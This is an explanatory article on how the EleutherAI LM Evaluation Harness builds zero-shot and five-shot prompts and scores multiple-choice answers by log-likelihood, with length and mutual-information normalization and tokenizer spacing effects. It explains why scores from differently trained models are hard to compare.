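# The EleutherAI LM Evaluation Harness: zero-shot and five-shot scoring, and why scores of differently trained models are hard to compare

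## What the harness is and what it measures

The EleutherAI LM Evaluation Harness is an open-source program for running benchmarks on language models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that also trains open models, maintains it and distributes it as the package lm-eval. A user chooses a model and one or more benchmarks. The harness turns each question into a prompt, passes it to the model, scores the output and prints a table of results. Researchers use these results to choose between models, to follow a model through training, and to argue that one training dataset or design is better than another. The last use is the hardest to justify because two published models rarely differ in only one respect.

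### Models and benchmarks

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from the company that hosts many of the open models and datasets, distinguishes two ways of testing a model, and the harness can do both. One is to compare the probabilities the model gives to a few candidate answers. The other is to let the model write and compare its text with the right answer.

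Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Developers then tune most base models on examples of instructions and conversations to produce instruction-tuned or chat models. A base model may continue a question with three more questions, as many web pages do, so testers can often learn more from the probabilities it assigns than from the text it writes. Tuning does not raise every score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (June 2024) reported that the tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 4.92 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while the base model scored 19.67. Random guessing scores 0 on that scale.

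A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Four of them come up constantly in work with the harness:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy.
- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, split into an Easy and a Challenge set.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a description of an everyday scene and four possible endings, one of them the real one.
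- GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic problems in words, and the model has to write out the answer, a number.

These tests are old. According to Hugging Face, models were already reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC by June 2024. But a large share of the published comparisons between base models uses them, and they show the mechanics of scoring more clearly than newer tests do.

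### The Key Problem

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney" are all correct. A program that accepts only the exact string "Canberra" rejects the last two, while one that searches for the word anywhere in the reply accepts the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra". The tester wants a tool that recognises when two sentences mean the same thing, but the best automatic tools for that are language models, which are the things under test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the harness, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, and much of the harness's design is a response to it.

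Testers can get around this difficulty in several ways, each with drawbacks. People can grade the replies, but this is slow and expensive, and graders make mistakes and have biases. Simple formulas can count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. They give the same result every time, but a good paraphrase may share few words with the reference. A second language model can act as judge, but then the tester faces the same difficulty in evaluating the judge. The tester can also restrict the possible answers so that checking becomes mechanical, usually by using multiple choice, or by comparing a final number with the known one. For some tasks, such as programming, the tester can run the result and see whether it works.

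Restricting the comparison to the listed options changes what the test measures. Hugging Face gives the example of a biology question on which a model earned the point because it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. Its most probable next word across the whole vocabulary was "Zygote", which was not among the options, so it would have got the question wrong if left to write freely. A multiple-choice score of this kind therefore measures whether the model ranks the right option above a few wrong ones. Doing so is evidence of knowledge, and for a weak model it may be the only evidence available, but it is easier than producing the answer unaided.

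### How a question passes through the harness

The harness defines each benchmark as a task, usually in a short configuration file. Biderman and colleagues print the file for ARC-Easy, which lists the dataset to download, a template for the prompt (the word "Question:", the question, then "Answer:" on a new line), the answer texts to score, the position of the correct one, the metric, and a version number. Changing the template and the list of answers can turn the same questions into a different test, in which the options appear in the prompt and the harness scores only their letters. EleutherAI supplies a default for every task and leaves the choice of benchmarks to the user.

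The harness's model interface takes in text and returns text or probabilities, handling each model's tokenization internally. The same task file therefore works for a small model on a laptop and a large one on a remote server. As a result, the harness also tests a model and its tokenizer together.

Between the task and the model travel requests, of three types.

| Request | What the harness sends | What comes back | Typical use |
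|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log-likelihood | A prompt and a possible continuation | How probable the continuation is after that prompt | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rolling log-likelihood | A whole text, with no prompt | How probable the text is from beginning to end | Measuring how well a model predicts ordinary documents |
| Generation | A prompt and a rule for when to stop | The text the model writes | GSM8K and other tasks with written answers |

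Not every model can handle all three request types. The chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic do not return the probabilities that the first two types need, so EleutherAI's page on the Python Package Index, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, lists them as supporting only generation. In practice, most published log-likelihood comparisons are of models whose weights anyone can download.

For example, one MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase and (D) through a different family of transporters. The answer key lists A. The harness loads the question from the dataset and fills in a template to produce a prompt containing the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". In a five-shot run, the prompt begins with five solved questions, which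 a zero-shot run omits. The harness then makes four requests, each pairing the same prompt with one of the four letters.

For each letter, the model returns a log-likelihood and, as EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* specifies, a yes-or-no flag for whether that letter was the most probable of all continuations. Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D, with the other 0.40 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. A has the highest probability of the four and is the correct answer, so the question scores 1. If B had been 0.31, the score would have been 0, the same as if the model had put nearly all the probability on D. The harness scores every question this way, averages the scores to get an accuracy, and reports a standard error.

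The official MMLU score is the mean over all questions. Some people instead average the 57 subject scores, which gives a subject with few questions as much weight as one with many. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points.

For a GSM8K problem, the harness instead sends a single generation request, and the model writes its working and its answer. A filter, which is a rule for processing the reply, then extracts the final number, and the harness compares it with the answer key. The harness may mark a correct answer wrong if its layout doesn't fit the filter's rule.

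### From GPT-3 to version 0.4.13

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which reported results on many benchmarks, obtained by prompting the model with no further training. The paper described most of the test set-ups with some care, but OpenAI did not release the code, so anyone with a rival model had to rebuild the tests. EleutherAI began the harness to do this and to compare its results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, a page that tracks the project's popularity, dates the harness from August 2020. Many tasks still follow GPT-3's prompts. The early numbered versions mostly added more tasks. EleutherAI's *Releases* lists GSM8K among the additions in 0.2.0.

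The harness became widely known through Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A team at the company had tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible, because the scores came without code and often used prompts chosen to raise the model's score. In 2023 the team set up a public ranking that ran every model through one fixed version of the harness, with the same questions in the same order on the same hardware. More than two million people visited it in ten months. Because the leaderboard's version stayed fixed while EleutherAI kept changing tasks and metrics, people who ran a newer harness got scores that did not match the leaderboard. For the second edition, in June 2024, Hugging Face worked with EleutherAI on an updated harness and replaced all the benchmarks with six harder ones.

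The leaderboard no longer operates. On 14 March 2025 a Hugging Face user, burtenshaw, announced that it was "completed, retired". *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, lists it among archived projects, with over 11,000 models. Clémentine Fourrier, who leads that team, says it ran for two years. The old results are still online. The harness's package page still describes the harness as the leaderboard's engine, which is out of date.

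EleutherAI (2023) rewrote the program as version 0.4.0, published on 4 December 2023 under the title "Major refactor". The new version moved task definitions out of program code and into the configuration files described above, which made prompts much easier to inspect and alter. It also made small differences between versions easier to overlook, and some of these can change scores substantially. According to the notes for version 0.4.2, new prompts and new rules for reading answers raised the score of an unchanged model, Orca 2, from 0% to 42% on a zero-shot reasoning test. A harness score is therefore hard to interpret without a version number.

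As of late November 2026, the current version was 0.4.13, released on 31 August. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* describes a coming version 0.5 that will let users switch a task between lettered options, plain continuation and written answers from the command line, and will still work with existing task files. The project had about 14,500 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, which measure attention more than use. The main evidence of use is EleutherAI's own statement that hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have used the harness.

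### Confounders

Two models evaluated with the same harness version and task file get the same test. The models may still differ in many ways, and these differences lead people to misinterpret the scores.

Suppose two base models are the same size, but one was trained on web pages and the other on web pages and textbooks. The second was also trained for twice as long. The first scores 38% on MMLU and the second 45%. Longer training tends to raise scores whatever the text, so it could account for some or all of the seven-point difference. It is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much came from the textbooks and how much from the longer training. The length of training is a confounder here, meaning a difference between the compared models, other than the one of interest, that also affects their scores.

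Whether something is a confounder depends on the question. Someone who only wants the model with the higher MMLU score can choose it without considering how it got that score. Confounders become a problem when someone tries to explain the difference, for example by claiming that "textbooks help" or "this design learns more from the same data".

Some confounders are much harder to see than the length of training. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own collection of text. Biderman and colleagues tested the model on ARC-Easy. It reached 72.4% when the harness scored the full text of each answer, but 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when the prompt listed the options and the harness scored their letters. Had the letters been the accepted convention, they argue, researchers could easily have concluded that the Pile was worthless as training data and wasted many hours of work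 and computing time on the wrong problem. The model scored poorly because it could not handle the lettered layout, so comparing it in that layout with a model that could would have confused knowledge of science with familiarity with lettered options.

The standard error reported with a harness score does not account for this. It estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark contained other questions of the same kind. A test ten times as long would reduce the standard error, but the seven-point gap between the two imaginary models would still be due partly to textbooks and partly to extra training, in unknown proportions.

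## How zero-shot and five-shot prompts are built

The number in "zero-shot" or "five-shot" is the number of solved examples that come before the test question in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same in both cases. The examples can affect the answer only because its predictions depend on all the preceding text.

### What the terms mean

The usual definitions come from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They set three ways of testing a model against fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples of one task:

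- Few-shot: the prompt contains k solved examples and then one unsolved question. For GPT-3, k was typically between 10 and 100, because that was how many examples fitted into its context window, the longest text a model can take in at once (2,048 tokens for GPT-3).
- One-shot: the prompt contains a description of the task in plain language and a single solved example.
- Zero-shot: the prompt contains only the description.

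Brown and colleagues thought zero-shot testing was "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not know what to produce without an example. For instance, a person who is asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash has to guess which columns to include. Brown and colleagues also thought that one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, gave the fairest comparison with people, who often work from a brief instruction.

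In the harness, "zero-shot" and "five-shot" refer only to the number of examples in the prompt. The description is optional and empty by default, so a zero-shot prompt, such as the default one for ARC-Easy, may contain no instruction. GPT-3's zero-shot setting did include a sentence telling the model what to do. Some older papers use "zero-shot" for any test without further training, even one with examples in the prompt.

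### Assembling the prompt

LM Evaluation Harness' *TaskConfig*, the reference page for task files, lists the parts that go into a prompt. In order, they are:

1. An optional description, such as a sentence saying that multiple-choice questions about a given subject follow.
2. The k solved examples, each made from a question template and the correct answer.
3. The test question, usually in the same template, without its answer.
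4. An answer cue, such as "Answer:" or "The answer is". Many tasks simply put the cue at the end of the question template.

Separators hold these parts together. By default, the harness puts one space between a question and its answer and a blank line between examples. Here is a made-up question as a zero-shot prompt, in a common lettered layout:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about earth science.

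Question: Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:
```

The five-shot version ends with exactly the same lines:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about earth science.

Question: Which layer of the Earth is liquid?
A. Crust
B. Mantle
C. Outer core
D. Inner core
Answer: C

Question: What causes the tides?
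A. The pull of the Moon and the Sun
B. Winds over the open ocean
C. Heat from the sea floor
D. Salt in the water
Answer: A

[three more solved questions]

Question: Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:
```

In the first prompt, a model might reasonably continue with "Nitrogen", "B", "(B)" or "The correct answer is B". In the second prompt, a single letter follows "Answer:" in all five examples, so another single letter is by far the most likely continuation.

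When a task asks the model to write its answer, the blank line that separates the examples is also the default signal to stop. A model that puts a blank line in the middle of its working would lose everything after it, unless the task file sets another stopping rule. The task file can also give the examples a different template from the test question, and then the examples don't show the exact layout that the model has to complete.

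A user normally sets k on the command line, but if a task file fixes the number of examples at zero, the harness ignores the user's number and only records this in its log. The task file can also override the number of shots shown in the results table, regardless of how many were in the prompt. The safest check is to read the prompts, and LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference* describes an option that prints the first few.

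### Where the examples come from

Most benchmarks are divided into a training split, a validation (or development) split for trying things out, and a test split for the final score. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task*, the harness takes the test questions from the test split, or from the validation split if there is no test split.

The examples in a five-shot prompt should come from outside the test set. The harness's *Task Class* code takes them from the split that the task file names for examples. If the file names none, the code uses the training split if there is one, then the validation split, and as a last resort the test split, with a warning against doing so. If the task file names the test split, the harness leaves the question being scored out of its own examples. The prompt still contains the answers to other test questions, but the model does not retain them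 from one prompt to the next.

Brown and colleagues had to make similar compromises. They normally drew the examples in GPT-3's prompts from a benchmark's training set. LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, had no suitable training set, so they used the development set. The original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had only one set of questions, so they drew the examples from that set.

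By default, the harness draws a new random set of examples for each test question. The task file can instead specify the first k examples in the split, particular examples by number, or examples written into the file itself. MMLU uses the first k, in their original order.

When the harness draws new examples for every question, a few unhelpful ones affect only a few questions, and their effects largely average out over a long test. Fixed examples let anyone reproduce the prompt exactly, but an unlucky set affects every question, and the standard error does not measure that effect.

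Random draws are repeatable if they start from the same seed, a number that determines the sequence a random-number generator produces. The harness has four seeds, which default to 0, 1234, 1234 and 1234. The fourth controls which examples are drawn, and LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points* shows that the harness saves it with the results. Two models tested with the same seed and task version normally get the same examples. But when a run is split between several processes, each process draws examples for its own share of the questions, so changing the number of processes can change which examples a question gets.

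### Prompts that are too long

Twenty-five examples may not fit into a small context window. If they don't, the harness typically cuts text from the start of the prompt, as Ryan (2025) explains in a blog post. This drops the description and the earliest examples but keeps the test question and the answer cue, which come last.

If each question takes 100 tokens, a 25-shot prompt needs about 2,600, counting the test question. A model with a 2,048-token window receives only the test question, 19 complete examples and roughly the second half of another, while a model with a long enough window receives all 25 examples. The table may still label both scores "25-shot". The number of examples that fit also depends on the tokenizer, since one model may need 100 tokens for a question that another splits into 130.

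### Chat templates

Developers train a chat model on conversations formatted with its chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The harness applies this template only if the person running it asks for it, so by default a chat model gets the same plain text as a base model.

Turning on the chat template changes the prompt's structure as well as its markers. LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* explains that each example becomes an exchange, with the question as a user message and the answer as the model's reply. A five-shot prompt therefore looks like a conversation in which the model has already answered five questions with a single letter each. The description moves into a system message, an instruction that comes before the conversation. The harness also drops the space before the answer, because the template adds its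 own spacing. A user can instead put all the examples into one message, which changes the prompt again.

The harness warns the user if a model seems to need a template and the user has not applied one. To detect such models, it looks for "inst" or "chat" in the model's name and settings, so it can miss the tuned versions of Google's Gemma models, whose names end in "it".

There is no obviously fair way to compare a base model with its chat version. Plain text suits the base model, but the chat version may do worse with it because such prompts were rare in its tuning data. If the tester applies the chat template only to the chat version, each model gets a familiar layout, but their prompts are no longer identical.

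### How the numbers of examples became conventions

Brown and colleagues varied the number of examples between benchmarks. More examples usually helped GPT-3, but not always, so where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried several numbers on the development set and used the best one on the test set. For StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, they used 70 examples. A researcher who used a fixed number for a new model and compared the result with GPT-3's published score therefore gave GPT-3 a small advantage.

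Later tables mostly used a fixed number of examples for each benchmark. The first Open LLM Leaderboard used 5 for MMLU and GSM8K, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC. The number for MMLU comes from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released the benchmark in 2020 and set aside five questions in each subject to serve as examples. The origin of the 10 and the 25 is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 had used the same numbers, but neither benchmark requires them.

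Conventional shot counts are worth following when comparing a new score with old ones. A 25-shot ARC score and a zero-shot ARC score come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

A leaderboard may not stick to its stated convention. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. In the thread *is the leaderboard 5 shot or 0 shot?*, a user, kristoph, asked which protocol its public ranking followed. The reply was that it was meant to be five-shot, but some commercial models had reported zero-shot results, so a score could be seen as the higher of the two.

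### What the examples do

GPT-3's own results show how much the effect varies. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the ending of an everyday scene | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a short story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
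| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Examples barely changed GPT-3's score on HellaSwag. The task is to continue a piece of ordinary text, which is what pretraining teaches, so the examples added little information about it. Examples nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions. GPT-3 must have learned many of the answers in pretraining, because it could not have learned them from a few dozen other questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training data, and that the examples let the model adapt.

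In LAMBADA, solved examples can show a model what form the answer should take. The answer is always the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a model may continue with a longer phrase that also fits. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples first. With several examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 10 points higher than it did zero-shot, while the smallest scored almost 20 points lower. With one example, every model scored lower than it did zero-shot, perhaps because one example was not enough to show the pattern. The zero-shot test used the original format, so these differences reflect both the examples and the new format.

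Examples also show which labels are allowed. A model asked whether a statement is right could answer "True", "Yes" or "Correct", and a test that scores only "True" and "False" penalises a model that tends to answer "Yes". One solved example of each kind is enough to show that the labels are "True" and "False".

The examples seem to teach the model little about how to get from a question to its answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. When the correct answers in the examples were replaced with random picks from the possible answers, accuracy typically fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no examples. Other changes to the examples, such as using unrelated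 text for the questions or random English words for the answers, often lowered accuracy far more.

So a large part of the benefit in these tests came from seeing the layout, the kind of text and the set of labels. This does not hold for every task. A GSM8K example contains several lines of working, so a model can copy the method as well as the layout. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on artificial tasks, such as removing random symbols from inside a word. Its accuracy rose as they added examples, even when the prompt already described the task. They left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training.

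### Order and bias

Examples can also bias a model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Tony Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that appeared most often in the examples and the one that appeared last. It also favoured labels that are common words. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%.

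To correct this bias, they replaced the test question with meaningless text, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. They then divided each label's probability for a real question by its probability for the meaningless text. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for "N/A", when the two should be equal, and gives them 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. The uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing gives about 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative", because the review made "positive" less likely than it was for "N/A". In their tests, this correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

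In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Yao Lu and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the examples in a prompt. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. With some orders, a model came close to the best published results, and with others it was close to guessing. An order that suited one model could be bad for another, so no single order was fair to all of them. Lu and colleagues also found a way to pick better orders without extra labelled data, by avoiding those that made the model give nearly every input the same answer. This gave a 13% relative improvement across eleven classification tasks.

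These experiments used GPT-2, GPT-3 and models of that period, mostly on short classification tasks where a bias towards one label does the most harm. The swings in later benchmark runs have been smaller but still matter. In one check, only shuffling the same five examples changed scores by up to three points, which is more than the score difference behind many published claims that one model is better than another.

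### Whether newer models still need examples

Instruction tuning removes one of the main reasons for using examples, because a chat model told to "reply with a single letter" will usually do so. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* recounts that in the summer of 2024, the team behind Tülu 3, a family of open instruction-tuned models, still used a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot tests, and that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU have since become mostly zero-shot for chat models. In these zero-shot tests, the model writes the letter of its answer, and the tester always takes the model's most probable output.

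Tuning can also make a model worse at using examples. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, attribute this to models losing some of what they learned in pretraining, or becoming too wordy. They partly undid the tuning by moving a tuned model's weights some of the way back towards those of its base model. This improved few-shot results across several model families but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. A five-shot test may therefore understate a chat model's knowledge.

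Examples in the prompt can hurt the performance of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In its 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek wrote that the model was sensitive to prompts and that few-shot prompts consistently made its performance worse. The company advised users to describe the problem and the desired output format directly. A likely reason is that the examples in many benchmarks go straight to a short answer, while reasoning models do well by working through a problem at length. This is one developer's observation about one model, and examples with long, careful working might do better.

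The benefit of examples also depends on model size. Somani (2024) argues that smaller models still benefit from several examples and that testers should continue to use them. The write-up is self-published and only weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern. Examples help most when a model has the relevant knowledge but hasn't learned what form the answer should take, which is still common among base models.

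### Why neither protocol is neutral

A zero-shot score depends partly on whether the model can already handle the format, as GPT-NeoX-20B's trouble with lettered options showed. A developer can raise zero-shot scores by adding exam-style questions to the training data, even if the model learns no more science from them.

Five examples reduce that advantage by showing every model the format, but models differ in how well they use the examples. Across 42 benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. On LAMBADA, switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompts widened the gap between their largest and smallest models by almost 30 points. Models of similar size can also differ, and GPT-NeoX-20B gained an unusually large amount from five examples.

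Suppose model A scores 55% zero-shot and 58% five-shot, while model B scores 41% and 60%. Someone choosing a model for users who type questions without examples should prefer A, at least on this evidence. Someone who can put five good examples in every prompt should prefer B, though only by two points. A researcher who wants to know which model learned more science from its training data can't tell from either score, because the scores also depend on how well each model knows the format and learns from examples.

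## How log-likelihood scoring picks an answer

When a prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, each answer is a single token, and the harness only has to compare four probabilities. In other tasks, including the default version of ARC, the harness scores the full text of each answer, and those texts can differ in length. There are several rules for scoring these longer answers, and they can pick different answers from the same model output.

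### The score of a phrase

A language model gives probabilities for one token at a time, so the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "liquid" a probability of 0.0055 after the prompt, and "water" a probability of 0.45 after the prompt followed by "liquid". The probability of "liquid water" is then 0.0055 × 0.45, or about 0.0025.

Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.0055 is about −5.2 and that of 0.45 is about −0.8, which gives "liquid water" a score of −6.0. Scores are never positive, and a score closer to zero means a more probable answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y1 to ym, this score, the log-likelihood, is:

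```
log P(y | x) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + ... + log p(ym | x, y1, ..., ym-1)
```

The harness takes the answer with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice. The metric acc is the share of questions on which that choice is correct.

Scoring an answer takes one run of the model, however many tokens the answer has. Biderman and colleagues describe how the harness joins the prompt and the answer, leaves off the last answer token, and passes the rest through the model. The last token can be left off because nothing after it needs predicting. At every position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, given all the text up to that point. If the prompt has 40 tokens and the answer has 3, the model receives 42 tokens and the harness uses only the last three outputs. The output after token 40 contains the probability of the first answer token, and the outputs after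 tokens 41 and 42 contain the other two.

Single-token answers take even less compute. After the prompt, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so one run gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D together.

### Why short answers have an advantage

The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so an extra token can lower a score but never raise it. If a question offered both "water" and "water vapour", and the tokenizer split "water" the same way in each, "water" would score at least as high as "water vapour" whatever the question. This is because the formula gives the probability that the model's continuation starts with the answer, whether or not it stops there. The score of "water" therefore includes every case in which the model would have written "water vapour".

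In this invented example, the question is "In what form does the air hold most of its water?" and the correct answer is "water vapour". The highest value under each scoring rule is in bold.

| Answer | Bytes | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per byte | Log-likelihood without the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 3 | 1 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −1.33 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| liquid water | 12 | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | **−0.50** | −8.5 | 2.5 |
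| water vapour | 12 | 3 | −7.2 | **−2.4** | −0.60 | −11.0 | **3.8** |

The raw log-likelihood picks "ice", which is short and common. The other columns show three ways to correct for this.

### Dividing by length

The simplest correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Here, this correction picks "water vapour". Brown and colleagues scored most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tasks this way.

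However, the result depends on the tokenizer. Suppose this model's tokenizer splits "vapour" into "vap" and "our". After "vap", the token "our" is almost certain, so it barely lowers the total log-likelihood but still adds one to the number of tokens. Another model might keep "vapour" whole and give the full phrase the same probability, but its average would be −7.2 ÷ 2 = −3.6, and "liquid water" would win with −3.0. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a short note on these rules, gives this dependence on the tokenizer as the reason the harness does not report scores divided by the number of tokens.

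Dividing by the length of the text itself avoids the problem, since "water vapour" has 12 bytes (the units in which computers store text) under any tokenizer. The harness reports the resulting accuracy as acc_norm. The note and the harness paper describe acc_norm as dividing by the number of bytes, but according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the current code divides by the number of characters for acc_norm and by bytes for a separate metric, acc_bytes.

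For plain English, dividing the log-likelihood by characters or by bytes gives the same result, because each letter takes one byte. The two methods can pick different answers when a question mixes scripts. "Tokyo" has five characters and five bytes, while "東京", the same name in Japanese, has two characters and six bytes.

In the example, dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its length in characters or bytes selects "liquid water", a wrong answer. The division corrects for the advantage "ice" gets from being short, but it cannot change the order of two answers of the same length.

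By default, a run on a multiple-choice task reports two accuracies, acc and acc_norm. A comparison between models makes sense only if it uses the same one for every model. With lettered options the two are equal, since every letter has the same length.

### Subtracting the answer's own probability

Length is only part of the reason why "ice" scores well. It is also a common word, which a model would consider fairly likely after almost any question. The third correction is close to the one that Zhao and colleagues used against biased labels, with a neutral text such as "Answer:" in place of the question. In logarithms, their division becomes a subtraction:

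```
score = log P(answer | question) - log P(answer | neutral text)
```

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. In the example, the question makes "ice" 2.7 times as probable, "liquid water" 12 times and "water vapour" 45 times, so "water vapour" scores highest.

The harness offers this as acc_mutual_info. It needs twice as many requests, because the model must also score every answer without the question. Brown and colleagues used a version of it for ARC and two other benchmarks. EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave for choosing those three was that it improved the results.

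### No rule is best everywhere

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful comparison of these rules, applying them to the same models and prompts on 16 test sets. The table shows zero-shot accuracies, in per cent, for the largest GPT-3 model. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four options, and CommonsenseQA has everyday-knowledge questions with five. In the last column, a short neutral phrase replaces the question.

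| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Mutual information | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |

On HellaSwag, going from raw to per-token scoring adds almost 20 points, far more than solved examples did in Brown and colleagues' tests.

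The last column helps explain the pattern. GPT-3 picked the right HellaSwag ending 43.5% of the time without seeing the start of the description, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are on topic but odd in themselves. An ending's own probability is therefore good evidence, and mutual information scoring subtracts it. In OpenBookQA, by contrast, choosing the most common phrase gives 10.6%, far below guessing, so raw scoring tends to favour wrong answers and the subtraction helps a lot. In ARC-Easy, Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers are stock phrases, which suits raw scoring.

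There are two proposed explanations for why dividing by length sometimes works. Models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so longer answers lose more in total. Length may also roughly indicate how probable the answer is without the question. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so an answer with more tokens is usually rarer. Dividing by the number of tokens would then have an effect similar to subtracting the answer's log-likelihood without the question.

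The scoring rule also changes the gap between models, and therefore the estimate of how much scale helps. On HellaSwag, the GPT-3 versions with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters are 23 points apart under raw scoring and 36 points apart under per-token scoring.

The way models are scored can even change which training data looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six Norwegian models of the same size and design that differed only in their training text. Two reasonable ways of scoring them on the same collection of tasks ranked them in nearly opposite orders. The two set-ups differed in five respects, including the question format and whether they divided scores by length, so the scoring rule was only part of the cause.

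### Spaces and tokenizers

The log-likelihood formula treats the prompt and answer as two separate strings of tokens. But a tokenizer may split the text differently when it processes the prompt and answer separately rather than together, and Biderman and colleagues point out that most widely used tokenizers aren't guaranteed to avoid this.

Spaces cause most of the trouble. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " ice" is a single token, different from "ice". If a prompt ended with "Answer:" and a space, the model would receive that space as its own token, and the harness would then score "ice" without one. That sequence rarely appeared in training, so the model may give the answer a low probability even if it would have given " ice" a high one right after the colon.

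The harness therefore ends the prompt at the colon and puts the space at the start of the answer. *LM Base Class*, the harness's specification for connecting a model, requires this for every model. If a task's prompt ends in a space, the harness moves the space into the answer.

Some tokenizers treat a leading space differently. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, from another evaluation library, checks each tokenizer before scoring, adding a space before the answer for tokenizers like GPT-2's and omitting it for those built with SentencePiece, a common tokenizer program. A forum thread titled *Tokenization* shows what can go wrong. A user encoded a line of text alone and got nine tokens, but only eight of them appeared when the same line followed another. The extra token was for the space at the start.

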